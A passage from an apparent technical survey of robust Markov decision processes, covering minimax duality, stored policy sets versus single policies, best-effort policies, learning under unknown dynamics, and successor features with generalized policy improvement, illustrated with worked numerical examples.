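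Under strong duality, the two ends are equal, so the value in the middle equals them too, and no stored set of policies, however large, has a better worst case than the best single policy. The second inequality also applies to any other way of using knowledge of the model, including solving the MDP from scratch once the model is known. Under strong duality, therefore, a planner who will learn the true model before acting can guarantee no more than one who never learns it.

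This result follows directly from the minimax theorem. It applies to compact convex sets of rewards, compact convex s-rectangular sets of dynamics and, as Grand-Clément shows, compact sa-rectangular sets even if they are not convex.

In the one-state example, action 1 gives reward $t$ and action 2 gives reward $1-t$, where $t$ can be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose the planner stores two policies, "always action 1" and "always action 2", and sees $t$ before choosing between them. The return is then $10\max(t, 1-t)$, which is 10 at $t = 0$ or $t = 1$ but 5 at $t = 1/2$. The guaranteed return is therefore 5, the same as for the single policy that picks each action with probability 1/2 at every step.

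The same thing happens with uncertain dynamics when the machine's breakdown probability can be anything from one quarter to three quarters. The best single policy is "always slow", which returns 2. A planner who also stores "always fast" and learns the breakdown probability can earn up to 3.11. But when that probability is above two thirds, "always slow" is better and still returns only 2.

### Mixtures and the number of stored policies

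With uncertain rewards, we can say which single policy matches a given set. Let $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_n$ be the occupancy measures of the stored policies, and let $\mathcal{R}$ be compact and convex. By the minimax theorem,

$$\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \max_i\; \mu_i^\top r \;=\; \max_{\lambda}\; \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \Big(\sum_i \lambda_i \mu_i\Big)^{\!\top} r,$$

where $\lambda$ ranges over all lists of $n$ probabilities that add up to 1. The right side is the guarantee of a mixture that runs stored policy $i$ with probability $\lambda_i$. So for every stored set, there is a mixture of its members with the same worst case.

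*Approximation Algorithms for Min-max-min Robust Optimization and K-Adaptability under Objective Uncertainty* (2021) uses the same relationship for yes-or-no decisions with uncertain costs. If the possible costs form a convex set, storing $k$ solutions is equivalent to committing to a weighted average of them. That average is usually impossible to carry out, since a firm cannot build 40% of a warehouse. Storing several solutions can therefore improve the worst case. An MDP planner can carry out an average by randomising, so storing several policies has no such advantage.

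A planner limited to deterministic stationary policies is in the same position as the firm. In the one-state example, each such policy guarantees 0 on its own, while storing both guarantees 5. More generally, suppose the rewards are linear in $d$ unknown numbers, which can take any values in a compact convex set. The best mixture then needs at most $d+1$ deterministic policies, and storing those policies gives the same guarantee as the mixture. In the one-state example, $d$ is 1, so two policies are enough.

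*Bounding the Optimal Number of Policies for Robust K-Adaptability* (2024) derives a bound for a much wider class of problems with integer decisions. This bound also grows linearly with the number of uncertain dimensions if the uncertainty affects only the objective, but it can grow exponentially if the uncertainty affects the constraints. Uncertain dynamics loosely resemble the second case because they change the flow constraints of an MDP. The resemblance is only loose because a policy can run under any dynamics, whereas a stored solution may violate an uncertain constraint and become unusable.

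With uncertain dynamics, the single policy that has the same guarantee as a set of policies need not be a mixture of the policies in that set. In the start-and-goal example with an extra reward of 1 for the second action, a planner who stores both "always the first action" and "always the second action" is guaranteed about 0.85, as is a planner with the best single policy. Picking one of the two stored policies at random and keeping to it guarantees at most 0.67. To guarantee 0.85, a single policy has to make a new random choice after every failure.

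The bound also applies to the problem that Zahavy and colleagues study. Their rewards are weighted sums of $d$ features, and the weights can form any vector of length at most 1. This set is convex and the dynamics are fixed, so strong duality holds. Suppose each feature indicates whether the agent is in one of $d$ kinds of state. After scaling by $1-\gamma$, the discounted shares of time spent in each kind add up to 1. An adversary who sets every weight to $-1/\sqrt{d}$ then gives every policy a scaled return of exactly $-1/\sqrt{d}$. Zahavy and colleagues prove that no set of policies can guarantee more than this, even if it contains every policy.

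If a single policy can spend an equal share of its time in each kind of state, it has the same guarantee. Its worst-case return is minus the length of its vector of time shares, or $-1/\sqrt{d}$. If no policy can do this, the best single policy is the one with the shortest vector, and by strong duality no set of policies can guarantee more.

A set of policies can still do much better than the single balanced policy under rewards other than the worst case. Suppose there are two kinds of state, with reward weights of 1 and 0. A policy that spends all its time in the first kind earns 1, while the balanced policy earns one half.

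### When a stored set does help

In the one-state example, the adversary holds the stored pair to 5 by choosing $t = 1/2$. If $t$ can only be 0 or 1, the adversary can't do this, and the pair guarantees 10. A single policy that cannot observe the rewards still guarantees only 5. Strong duality fails in this case, and the pair's advantage of 5 equals the full duality gap. If $t$ can also be 0.4, the pair's guarantee falls to 6.

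The result is similar for the machine with two candidate rewards. The best single policy returns 2.2 under both rewards, while a planner who stores "always slow" and "always fast" and sees which reward applies gets 2.4.

Storing a set of policies is not always worthwhile, even when the list of models is finite. If the machine's breakdown probability is either one quarter or three quarters, the guarantee is 2 with or without a stored set. The uncertainty is sa-rectangular, so the adversary can make running fast as bad as possible without making running slowly any better. In the one-state example, by contrast, lowering one action's reward raises the other's, and a planner who sees the rewards can take advantage of this.

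When the dynamics are uncertain, a set of policies can help even if the uncertainty set is convex. Suppose a planner chooses between two routes, each with two gates, and receives an undiscounted reward of 1 at a fixed later time if at least one gate on the chosen route is open. Each gate is open independently of the others, with probability $p$ on the first route and $1-p$ on the second, where $p$ can be any number from 0 to 1.

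The first route succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^2$ and the second with probability $1-p^2$. A planner who sees $p$ and takes the better route succeeds with probability at least 3/4, with the minimum at $p = 1/2$. A planner who has to commit without knowing $p$ can guarantee only 1/2, by choosing between the routes with a fair coin, because the first route always fails at $p = 0$ and the second always fails at $p = 1$. History does not help because the only decision comes before the first gate. The possible kernels form a line segment, which is convex, but the same $p$ affects several states, so the set is not rectangular.

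| Example | What is uncertain | Guarantee of the best single policy | Guarantee of two stored policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, $t$ from 0 to 1 | Rewards | 5 | 5 |
| One state, $t$ either 0 or 1 | Rewards | 5 | 10 |
| Machine, breakdown probability from 1/4 to 3/4 | Dynamics | 2 | 2 |
| Two routes, $p$ from 0 to 1 | Dynamics | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Worst-case planning returns one policy in all four cases, including the two where a stored set of policies would guarantee more. The solution is a single policy because the planner maximises the worst case before the model is known, not because the dynamics are uncertain. The kind of uncertainty does affect whether committing to one policy lowers the guarantee. With uncertain rewards, the commitment does not lower it if the uncertainty set is compact and convex. With uncertain dynamics, convexity is not enough, so a set of policies could improve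 the worst case in more problems.

Experiments in robust optimisation also show that preparing several solutions can help when the uncertainty is discrete. *Min-Max-Min Robustness for Combinatorial Problems with Discrete Budgeted Uncertainty* (2019) considers problems in which a limited number of costs can jump to a higher level. Its methods for preparing several solutions gave significantly better worst cases than the best single solution. Some of the gain may have arisen because the single solution could not be random, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to MDPs.

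The same work shows that most of these problems are NP-hard, and that even computing the worst-case cost of a given set of solutions is NP-hard. For a finite list of scenarios, *Bounding the Optimal Number of Policies for Robust K-Adaptability* proves that it is NP-hard to find the smallest number of stored solutions needed to do as well as choosing freely once the scenario is known. It also gives a greedy method that approximates this number when no other decisions must be made in advance.

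### Benefits that the worst case does not measure

Even when duality holds, a set of policies can be well worth storing. If $t$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the stored pair in the one-state example earns 7.5 on average, compared with 5 for the coin toss. Its return is higher for every $t$ except 1/2. This advantage does not affect the worst-case criterion, which depends only on the lowest return.

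Minimising regret would give a different answer. The stored pair always includes the best policy for the true $t$, so its regret is zero. Any single policy that cannot observe the rewards has a regret of at least 5 at $t = 0$ or $t = 1$. A planner who prefers to minimise regret, as Regan and Boutilier do, therefore has a reason to store both policies, even though strong duality holds for the return.

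All these benefits depend on the planner learning the model before acting. This is realistic when the uncertainty is about which task someone will assign, but less so in the aircraft routing problem, where the pilot sees the weather develop without ever learning the true storm probabilities.

### Choosing among several optimal policies

Worst-case planning returns one policy, but many others may be equally good. With compact convex s-rectangular dynamics, the planner can freely combine optimal choices for different states, because the robust Bellman equation has a separate maximum for each state. If two actions tie in each of 100 states, there are $2^{100}$ deterministic policies with the same worst-case value.

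A maximin policy cannot be worse than another policy in every model, because the other policy would then have a better worst case. But it can be equal in the worst model and worse in all the others. To avoid such policies, *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) proposes looking among the policies with the best worst case for one that is also best-effort. A policy is best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it, where strict dominance means doing at least as well under every kernel in the uncertainty set and better under at least one. This is Pareto optimality with each kernel treated as a separate objective.

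Their example has two states and a discount factor of 0.9. The process starts in state 1, which gives no reward, while state 2 gives a reward of 1 at every step. The first action in state 1 leads to state 2 with probability $\xi$, and the second does so with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. From state 2, the process returns to state 1 with probability 0.5.

In the worst case, $\xi = 0$ and the process never leaves state 1. Every policy then returns 0, so every policy is optimal under the worst-case criterion. But the second action is better for any positive $\xi$, so always taking it is the only best-effort policy. At $\xi = 0.1$, this policy returns 2.47, compared with 1.41 for always taking the first action. At $\xi = 0.5$, the returns are 6.21 and 4.50.

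Abate and colleagues prove that for s-rectangular sets there is always a policy that is both optimal in the worst case and best-effort. Their algorithm finds one by narrowing down the candidates:

1. Find the policies with the best worst-case return. If there is only one, it is best-effort, because any policy that dominated it would have an equally good worst case.
2. Otherwise, keep those with the highest return under the most favourable kernel. If only one is left, it is best-effort for a similar reason.
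3. If several are left, find a worst-case and a best-case kernel. In each state, keep the actions for which the return rises fastest as the probabilities start to move from the worst case towards the best.
4. If there is still a tie, keep the actions for which the return falls most slowly as the probabilities start to move back from the best case.

Comparing slopes works because the return is a ratio of two linear functions when the transition probabilities change in only one state, along a straight line. Two such curves that meet at both ends of the line either coincide or do not meet in between, so the curve that rises faster from the worst case stays higher until the other end. The proof for the whole uncertainty set also requires the line to pass through the set's interior, and Abate and colleagues treat the exceptions separately.

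Tests of the method used grids where an agent has to reach a goal in as few steps as possible but sometimes slips and stays where it is. The agent has two actions for each direction. One has a fixed probability of slipping, and the other has a range of possible probabilities with that fixed value as its maximum. The two actions have the same worst case, but only the second is best-effort.

PRISM, a widely used program for analysing MDPs, chose the best-effort action in 21% to 90% of states. The share depended mainly on which action came first in the model file, since PRISM tended to keep the first optimal action it found. A second run of value iteration, restricted to the optimal actions and using the best-case probabilities, raised the share to 100% in every test. The second run increased the running time from about two seconds to about four on grids with 100 or 900 states, and by about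 11% on grids with 10,000 states.

Abate and colleagues also wrote their own program for s-rectangular sets and tested it on grids of up to 900 states. Optimising for the best case took about two thirds longer than robust value iteration, while comparing slopes added less than 10%. Both methods chose the best-effort action everywhere. These tests show that the method works and takes little extra computation, but they don't show how often such ties occur in practice, because the grids had a tie built into every direction of movement.

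The method has two limitations. It considers only policies whose worst-case returns are exactly equal, so it would reject a policy with a slightly lower guarantee and much higher returns outside the worst case. Abate and colleagues suggest including nearly optimal policies as a next step. The method also compares only stationary policies, and a policy that uses the history may dominate a stationary one, as in the start-and-goal problem with two candidate kernels.

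A best-effort policy can still be very cautious. In the example with a safe and a risky action, where the risky action ends all reward with a probability between 0.05 and 0.3, always playing safe is the only optimal policy, so it is best-effort. It returns 10 whatever the probability is. If the probability is 0.05, always taking the risk would return 13.79. No single policy can collect any of that extra 3.79 without lowering the guarantee, because at 0.3 taking the risk even once brings the return below 10. A planner who stored both policies and learned the probability before acting could collect all of it and still guarantee 10.

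## A single policy that learns which dynamics it faces

Stored policies help only if the planner learns the true model before acting. A history-dependent policy can gather evidence while it runs, as the switching plans in the start-and-goal example did after a failure. When mistakes do little harm and the same decision keeps coming up, one such policy can do almost as well as a planner who knew the dynamics from the start.

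### One try, then the right action

Grand-Clément shows this with an example that has three states: a start, a good state and a bad state. The good state gives a reward of 1 and the other two give 0. Two actions are available at the start. Under kernel 1, the first action leads to the good state and the second to the bad one. Kernel 2 swaps these destinations. Under both kernels, the process always returns to the start from the good or bad state. The adversary picks one of the two kernels before the process begins.

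With a discount factor of 0.9, a planner who knows the kernel reaches the good state at every second step and earns

$$\gamma + \gamma^3 + \gamma^5 + \cdots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2} \approx 4.74.$$

A stationary policy that takes the first action with probability $x$ earns $x$ times this amount under kernel 1 and $1-x$ times it under kernel 2. The best choice is $x = 1/2$, which guarantees 2.37.

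A policy that learns chooses at random on its first visit to the start. If it reaches the good state, it repeats the same action forever, and otherwise it switches to the other action forever. It can be wrong only once, so it earns

$$\gamma\left(\frac12 + \frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2}\right) \approx 4.29$$

under either kernel. No policy can guarantee more. The first choice cannot depend on the kernel, so under one of the two kernels it is right at most half the time. Even a planner who refuses to randomise can guarantee 3.84 by trying the first action and switching if it fails.

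This single policy combines two behaviours, "always the first action" and "always the second action", with a rule for choosing between them. The policy has to remember what happened in earlier steps. If it depended only on the current state and the step number, its returns under the two kernels would add up to 4.74, so the lower one would be at most 2.37.

Learning takes longer when the evidence is noisy. Suppose the right action leads to the good state with probability 0.8 and the wrong one with probability 0.2. A policy that knows which action is right has a value of 3.79, and the best stationary policy still guarantees 2.37. Committing to an action after the first outcome guarantees 3.06. A policy that keeps counting outcomes, and always takes the action that looks better so far, guarantees about 3.3.

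### When there is nothing to learn

Let $p$ be the probability that the first action leads to the good state, and $1-p$ the probability that the second one does. If the adversary can choose any $p$ from 0 to 1, it picks $p = 1/2$. Both actions then lead to the good state half the time, so every policy earns 2.37, even one that learns from the outcomes.

This agrees with the main theorem for uncertain dynamics. Only the start has uncertain transitions, so the uncertainty set is s-rectangular. Once the set includes every mixture of the two kernels, it is also convex, and a stationary policy is enough. Grand-Clément shows that adding all the mixtures to any compact s-rectangular set leaves the best guarantee of a stationary policy unchanged. Adding them removes the extra amount that a history-dependent policy could have guaranteed.

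Whether to include values of $p$ between 0 and 1 depends on what the planner is unsure of. If an installer may have crossed two wires, $p$ is either 0 or 1, and no possible wiring gives $p = 1/2$. Adding that value to make the problem easier to solve would lower the guarantee from 4.29 to 2.37. If $p$ is instead a frequency that the planner has estimated from a few trials, it may well be 1/2.

Even when every mixture is possible, learning can increase reward outside the worst case. The policy that commits after the first outcome earns 2.37 at $p = 1/2$, 3.06 at $p = 0.8$ and 4.29 at $p = 1$. The stationary coin toss earns 2.37 at every $p$. The learning policy is therefore better at every $p$ except 1/2, where they tie, but the two are equal under the worst-case criterion.

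Learning from rewards follows the same pattern. In the one-state example, a planner can guarantee 5 if it never sees the rewards and 10 if it knows them in advance. If it sees them during play, it can guarantee 9.5 when only two reward functions are possible, but only 5 when every mixture of the two is allowed.

### Learning in the long run

Learning can still help when the uncertainty set is convex, if the set also links different states. In the earlier two-route example, where one unknown $p$ governs all the gates, a single trip has a guaranteed success probability of 1/2, or 3/4 if someone reveals $p$ first. Suppose the planner repeats the trip with the same $p$. A stationary policy still succeeds on only half the trips in the worst case. A policy that counts open gates can estimate $p$ and settle on the better route, so in the long run it succeeds on at least 3/4 of the trips.

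Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, prove that a policy has the best possible worst-case long-run average reward if its expected regret grows more slowly than the number of steps under every kernel in the set, whatever the shape of the set. Regret here is the total reward by which the policy falls short of earning the best average for the true kernel at every step.

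Under each kernel, the learning policy eventually matches the best average reward any policy can achieve. Its worst-case average is therefore the lowest of these best averages, which is also what the planner would get if the adversary had to choose first. So strong duality holds for history-dependent policies, even without rectangularity.

The result requires that such a policy exists, and it may not exist if mistakes are permanent. In Wang and Si's counterexample, one action leads to a state with reward 1 forever and the other to a state with reward 0 forever, and which action is the good one depends on which of two kernels is the true one. The planner chooses only once, so every policy has an average regret of at least 1/2 per step under at least one of the kernels. Wang and Si rule this out by assuming that under every kernel the planner can get from any state to any other, except for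 states that the process eventually leaves for good under every stationary policy. Under this assumption, the regret of known learning algorithms grows slowly.

The average reward also hides the cost of learning. A typical bound on regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the total loss has no limit even though the loss per step vanishes. Wang and Si reduce this cost with a policy that starts by assuming the worst kernel in the set:

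1. It follows the best stationary policy for that kernel and keeps testing whether the observed transitions fit it.
2. If the test rejects the kernel, it switches to a learning algorithm for the rest of the current stage.
3. It then starts again with a longer stage and a test that is less likely to raise a false alarm.

The total shortfall from the guaranteed average then stays below a constant, however long the process runs. If the true kernel allows a higher average reward than the worst kernel, the extra reward eventually makes up for the reward lost while learning.

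### Dynamics that change during play

Past observations are useful only if the dynamics stay the same. Suilen and colleagues call the uncertainty static if the adversary must keep its first choice and dynamic if it can choose again at every step. Grand-Clément divides the dynamic case into three models, according to what the adversary sees before each choice. In all three, the adversary knows the earlier states and actions.

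In the first model, the adversary sees the current state and the planner's action and chooses a next-state distribution for that pair only, so any restriction that links different pairs has no effect. The problem is equivalent to one with a fixed kernel from the smallest sa-rectangular set that contains $\mathcal{P}$.

In the second model, the adversary sees the state but not the action. Restrictions linking the actions in one state still apply, but those linking different states do not. A stationary policy is again optimal, and it has the same guarantee as it would against a fixed kernel from the smallest s-rectangular set containing $\mathcal{P}$. Neither result requires $\mathcal{P}$ to be convex. Past transitions don't help the planner, because the adversary can choose differently next time.

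The three-state example shows how much these details matter.

| What the adversary can do | Best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Fix kernel 1 or 2 and reveal it to the planner | 4.74 |
| Fix kernel 1 or 2 in secret | 4.29 |
| Fix any mixture of the two in secret | 2.37 |
| Choose kernel 1 or 2 again at each step, before the action | 2.37 |
| Choose kernel 1 or 2 again at each step, after the action | 0 |

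In the last row, the adversary sees the action and then picks the kernel under which that action leads to the bad state. Seeing the action can help the adversary even when there is only one decision. In an example by Suilen and colleagues, each of two actions leads to a reward of 50 or 100. The chance that the first action leads to 50 equals the chance that the second leads to 100, and the adversary can set it anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. The planner can guarantee an expected reward of 75 if the adversary doesn't see the action, but only 55 if it does.

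In the third model, the adversary must choose a kernel before it sees the current state. If $\mathcal{P}$ is s-rectangular, this makes no difference, because the adversary can prepare a separate choice for every state. Otherwise it has to compromise between the states that the process might be in. Its task resembles a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the decision maker has only partial information about the current state and acts on a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state.

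Here the belief is easy to compute. The adversary knows the previous state and action and the kernel it chose then, so its belief about the current state is the next-state distribution $P(s,a)$ from the previous step. Against a stationary policy $\pi$, the worst-case return from belief $b$ satisfies

$$w(b) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_s b(s) \sum_a \pi(s,a)\Big[\, r_P(s,a) + \gamma\, w\big(P(s,a)\big) \Big],$$

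where $r_P(s,a)$ is the expected reward under $P$. This is a Bellman equation with beliefs in place of states. It has exactly one solution, but there are infinitely many beliefs.

An adversary of this kind can do far more damage than one that must keep the same kernel throughout. For example, suppose a process has two states, a single action, and a reward of 1 whenever it stays where it is. One kernel sends both states to state 1, the other sends both to state 2, and the adversary can use any mixture. It can alternate between the two kernels so that the process moves at every step, which makes the return 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the worst fixed mixture still gives a return of 4.99.

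The planner may also have to change its behaviour over time, even though it learns nothing about the adversary's next choice. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the planner is equally likely to start in state A or state B. In A it chooses between two actions, one that wins a prize of 1 under kernel 1 and another that wins it under kernel 2. The wrong choice ends the game. From B, kernel 1 also ends the game, while kernel 2 moves the planner to A, where it can try for the prize later.

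At the first step, the adversary doesn't know which state the planner is in. Kernel 2 is less attractive to the adversary because it gives a planner in B a second chance, so the planner should favor the action that wins under kernel 1. At the second step, the adversary knows that any planner still playing is in A, so the planner should choose each action with equal probability. With a discount factor of one half, the best policy takes the first action with probability 5/8 at the first step and 1/2 at the second. This guarantees 5/16, compared with 3/10 for the best stationary policy.

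### Finite lists of environments

If the dynamics are fixed but unknown to the planner, and there are finitely many candidates, the problem is a multiple-environment MDP, which Raskin and Sankur studied for two kernels. All the environments have the same states and actions, and a policy's value is its result in the worst environment. Most work on these models is about the probability of reaching a target or meeting some other condition. There is usually no discounting, so the planner can take as long as it needs to learn.

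*The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* illustrates two kinds of learning with playing cards. In the first game, one card is missing from a deck of 52. The planner can look at the top card and reshuffle as often as it wants, and then has one chance to name the missing card. It can win with probability 1 by waiting until it has seen 51 different cards, which takes about 230 draws on average, and then naming the one it hasn't seen.

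In the second game, the deck has 53 cards because one card appears twice, and the planner has to name the duplicate. No single draw rules out any candidate, but the planner can draw many times and name the card that came up most often. A standard probability bound shows that about 2,150 draws are enough to be right 95% of the time. More draws bring the probability of being right as close to 1 as desired, but it never reaches 1 because a misleading run is always possible.

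The 2025 paper proves that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a planner can get arbitrarily close to certain success in every environment. Such problems can be solved with polynomial memory but may take exponential time. If the number of environments is fixed, this problem can be solved in polynomial time. If the required success probability is below 1, the problem is NP-hard even with two environments.

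For general POMDPs, both questions are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer them in every case. The hidden state of a POMDP can change at every step, but here the environment never changes, so once a transition has ruled out an environment, it stays ruled out.

### Planning with beliefs

A Bayesian planner starts with a probability $b(i)$ for each environment $i$ and maximises the average return under these probabilities. After taking action $a$ in state $s$ and reaching $s'$, it updates them by Bayes' rule:

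$$b'(i) = \frac{b(i)\,P_i(s,a,s')}{\sum_j b(j)\,P_j(s,a,s')}.$$

The current state and belief contain everything in the history that matters for later decisions. In the noisy version of the three-state example, a planner starts with even odds on which action is right. If the first action succeeds, the probability that it is the right one rises to 0.8, and a second success raises it to 0.94.

The planning problem then becomes an ordinary MDP in which each state pairs an original state with a belief about the dynamics. This MDP is hard to solve because the number of beliefs can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Grand-Clément calls the Bayesian problem a multi-model MDP. It is the same averaging problem that is NP-hard even with only two kernels. Trained networks that infer the dynamics from recent experience avoid computing the exact solution.

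Bayesian and worst-case planning are closely related. The return vectors of history-dependent policies form a convex set, so a minimax theorem gives

$$\max_\pi \min_i R(\pi; P_i, r) \;=\; \min_b \max_\pi \sum_i b(i)\, R(\pi; P_i, r).$$

The best guarantee is therefore what a Bayesian planner expects to earn under the least favourable starting belief. In the original three-state example, this belief assigns each kernel a probability of 1/2, and the value is 4.29. A planner who assigns kernel 1 a probability of 0.8 starts with the first action and expects to earn 4.56, but earns only 3.84 if kernel 2 is true.

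This also explains the difference between 4.29 and 2.37. If the adversary tosses a coin once to choose between the kernels, the planner can learn which one it faces. Fixing the even mixture is equivalent to tossing a new coin at every visit to the start, so the planner can't use earlier tosses to predict the next one.

Sometimes the planner is unsure of the environment and can only partly observe the state. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) notes that uncertain dynamics, uncertain rewards and an uncertain starting state are equivalent in this setting. We can turn uncertain dynamics into an uncertain starting state by making the environment's number part of the hidden state. We can turn them into uncertain rewards by drawing that number uniformly at random from $n$ environments and letting candidate reward $j$ equal $n$ times the usual reward if the number is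 $j$, and zero otherwise. A policy's expected return under reward $j$ then equals its expected return in environment $j$.

Uncertain rewards are therefore no easier than uncertain dynamics when part of the state is hidden. The linear program for uncertain rewards required the planner to see the whole state, which here would include the environment's number. The same paper shows that the worst-case problem over a finite number of steps is PSPACE-complete, even if an approximate answer is enough. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) points out that ordinary POMDPs are also PSPACE-complete over a finite number of steps, and undecidable over an infinite horizon with discounting.

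## Combining stored policies when only the reward changes

A planner who doesn't know the dynamics has to learn about them while acting. A planner who knows the dynamics and is told the reward before the process starts has nothing left to explore. It could solve the new MDP from scratch, but for something like a walking robot that means another long training run. Reusing policies stored from earlier tasks can be faster, provided the planner can quickly work out how well each would do under the new reward.

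### Successor features

Suppose that every reward the planner might face is a weighted sum of $d$ known features:

$$r_w(s,a) = w^\top \phi(s,a).$$

The feature vector $\phi(s,a)$ describes what happens at a step, and the weights $w$ determine how much each feature contributes to the reward. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a firm that makes several goods on stable production lines while prices vary. The features are the quantities produced, and each new price list is a new $w$.

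The successor features of a policy $\pi$ are the discounted feature totals that it expects to collect after taking action $a$ in state $s$:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t) \;\Big|\; s_0 = s,\, a_0 = a,\, \pi\right].$$

The weights are the same at every step, so they can be taken outside the sum. The action value of $\pi$, meaning its return from $s$ if it starts with action $a$, is therefore a single dot product:

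$$Q^\pi_w(s,a) = w^\top \psi^\pi(s,a).$$

Successor features are occupancies, counted from the given state and action, when every state-action pair has its own feature. Using fewer features keeps only the totals that can affect a reward.

Successor features also satisfy a Bellman equation, with features in place of rewards:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \phi(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, \psi^\pi(s',\pi(s')),$$

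written here for a deterministic policy. A learning algorithm that can estimate a policy's value can therefore estimate its successor features too, one feature at a time.

### Choosing once or choosing in every state

Given the new $w$, the set-max policy compares the stored policies once, at the start, and keeps to the best one. Generalized policy improvement (GPI) makes a fresh comparison in every state. It looks at each action, finds the stored policy that would do best after that action, and takes the action with the highest value:

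$$\pi^{\text{GPI}}(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i\; w^\top \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a).$$

In this example, a courier robot collects parcels and letters, with $\gamma = 1/2$. A job starts in the east room or the west room with equal probability. The east room holds one parcel, and the room beyond it holds one parcel and four letters. The west room holds one letter, and the room beyond it holds one letter and four parcels. The robot can take all the items of one kind from one room, and the job then ends. Walking to the next room takes one step.

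The two features are the numbers of parcels and letters taken. The robot has stored the best policies for $w = (1,0)$, when only parcels count, and $w = (0,1)$, when only letters count. The parcel policy takes the parcel in the east room, but walks on from the west room to reach the four parcels. The letter policy does the opposite. In either of the further rooms, each policy takes the kind of item that its reward counts.

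A customer now offers 3 for a parcel and 2 for a letter. The table gives the successor features for each first action, followed by the action value under $w = (3,2)$.

| Start | Stored policy | Take what is here | Walk on |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | Parcel | (1, 0), worth 3 | (0.5, 0), worth 1.5 |
| East | Letter | (1, 0), worth 3 | (0, 2), worth 4 |
| West | Parcel | (0, 1), worth 2 | (2, 0), worth 6 |
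| West | Letter | (0, 1), worth 2 | (0, 0.5), worth 1 |

The parcel policy earns 3 from the east room and 6 from the west room, an average of 4.5. The letter policy earns 4 and 2, an average of 3. The set-max policy therefore runs the parcel policy and earns 4.5.

An agent using GPI walks on from both rooms, because walking on has the highest value in each: 4 in the east room and 6 in the west room. In the room beyond the east room, it takes the letters, which are worth 8, rather than the parcel, which is worth 3. In the room beyond the west room, it takes the parcels, which are worth 12, rather than the letter, which is worth 2. Its average return is 5, which is the best possible and more than either stored policy earns.

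Both stored policies contribute to this result. A robot that used only the parcel policy's action values would take the parcel in the east room, because walking on has a value of just 1.5 under that policy, which would then pick up another single parcel.

### Why GPI cannot do worse

Let $V_{\max}(s)$ be the highest value of any stored policy in state $s$. The argument that GPI achieves at least this value from every state has three steps.

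1. Suppose the planner uses GPI for one step and afterwards follows the stored policy that gave the chosen action its high rating. GPI considered every action, including the first action of the best stored policy for $s$. The result is therefore worth at least $V_{\max}(s)$.
2. At the next state $s'$, the planner can switch to whichever stored policy is best from there. Switching cannot lower the value, so one step of GPI followed by the best stored policy is still worth at least $V_{\max}(s)$.
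3. The same reasoning applies at $s'$, so the planner can replace another step with GPI, then another. After $k$ steps of GPI the guarantee still holds, and discounting shrinks whatever comes later to zero as $k$ grows.

GPI therefore earns at least as much as the set-max policy on average over starting states. The set-max policy earns the highest average of any single stored policy, while GPI earns at least the average of the highest stored value at each starting state, which cannot be smaller. In the example, these averages are 4.5 and 5. Zahavy and colleagues use this fact to extend their results from set-max policies to GPI, because GPI guarantees any return that the set-max policy guarantees.

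The guarantee compares GPI with the stored policies and not with the best policy for the new reward. GPI considers one free action followed by behaviour that is already in store, so it can miss a route that needs two or more unfamiliar actions in a row. Barreto and colleagues bound the shortfall when each stored policy is optimal for its own weights $w_j$. From any state and action, GPI loses at most

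$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\, \phi_{\max}\, \min_j \lVert w - w_j \rVert$$

compared with the best policy, where $\phi_{\max}$ is the length of the longest feature vector. The planner does well if it has already solved a similar task. The bound can be very loose, however. The parcel policy is also optimal for $w = (3,0)$, which is a distance of 2 from the customer's offer, and $\phi_{\max}$ is 4. The bound then allows a loss of 32 in a problem where no action is worth more than 12 and GPI in fact loses nothing.

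### Random mixtures

If the robot tosses a coin before each job to choose between the parcel policy and the letter policy, its expected return is the average of 4.5 and 3, or 3.75. If it tosses the coin at every step instead, it sometimes walks past a parcel and picks up the single parcel in the next room, and its expected return falls to 2.81, below that of both stored policies.

A mixture loses more when the other policy is worse for the current task. If the reward is 1 for each parcel and −1 for each letter, the parcel policy earns 1.5 and the letter policy earns −1.5, so the coin toss earns 0 on average. GPI still earns 1.5, and adding more bad policies to the store could not reduce that.

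Mixtures are useful in worst-case planning because they hedge against an unknown reward, and a planner who knows the reward has no reason to hedge.

### What the guarantee depends on

The features must be able to express the new reward. The courier's features count items, so no choice of $w$ can represent a bonus for finishing within one step, or a payment that depends on which room a letter came from. The robot would need another feature and would have to calculate that feature's discounted total for every stored policy.

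The planner also needs $w$. If it isn't given, the planner can estimate it by linear regression on examples of rewards. The courier needs to see only one payment for parcels and one for letters, while a system with hundreds of noisy features needs many more examples.

Finally, the successor features have to be accurate. If every estimated action value is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, Barreto and colleagues prove that GPI is worse than the best stored policy by at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.9, errors of 0.1 could lower the value by up to 2. Overestimates are the main danger because GPI takes a maximum over all policies and actions, and the more estimates it compares, the more likely the highest one is too high. Large weights also magnify errors in the successor features, since $w$ multiplies them.

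The method worked well in early experiments despite such errors. Barreto and colleagues tested it in a simulated four-room building where an agent collected objects of three classes on its way to a goal. The rewards for the classes changed every 20,000 steps, over a sequence of 250 tasks. With successor features and GPI, the agent's average return was more than double that of an earlier method for reusing policies, which earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. Versions of the agent that had to learn their own features from the first 20 tasks reached good performance sooner than the version with exact features, possibly because the learned features were active almost everywhere and gave the agent more to learn from at each step.

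### From a list of policies to a family

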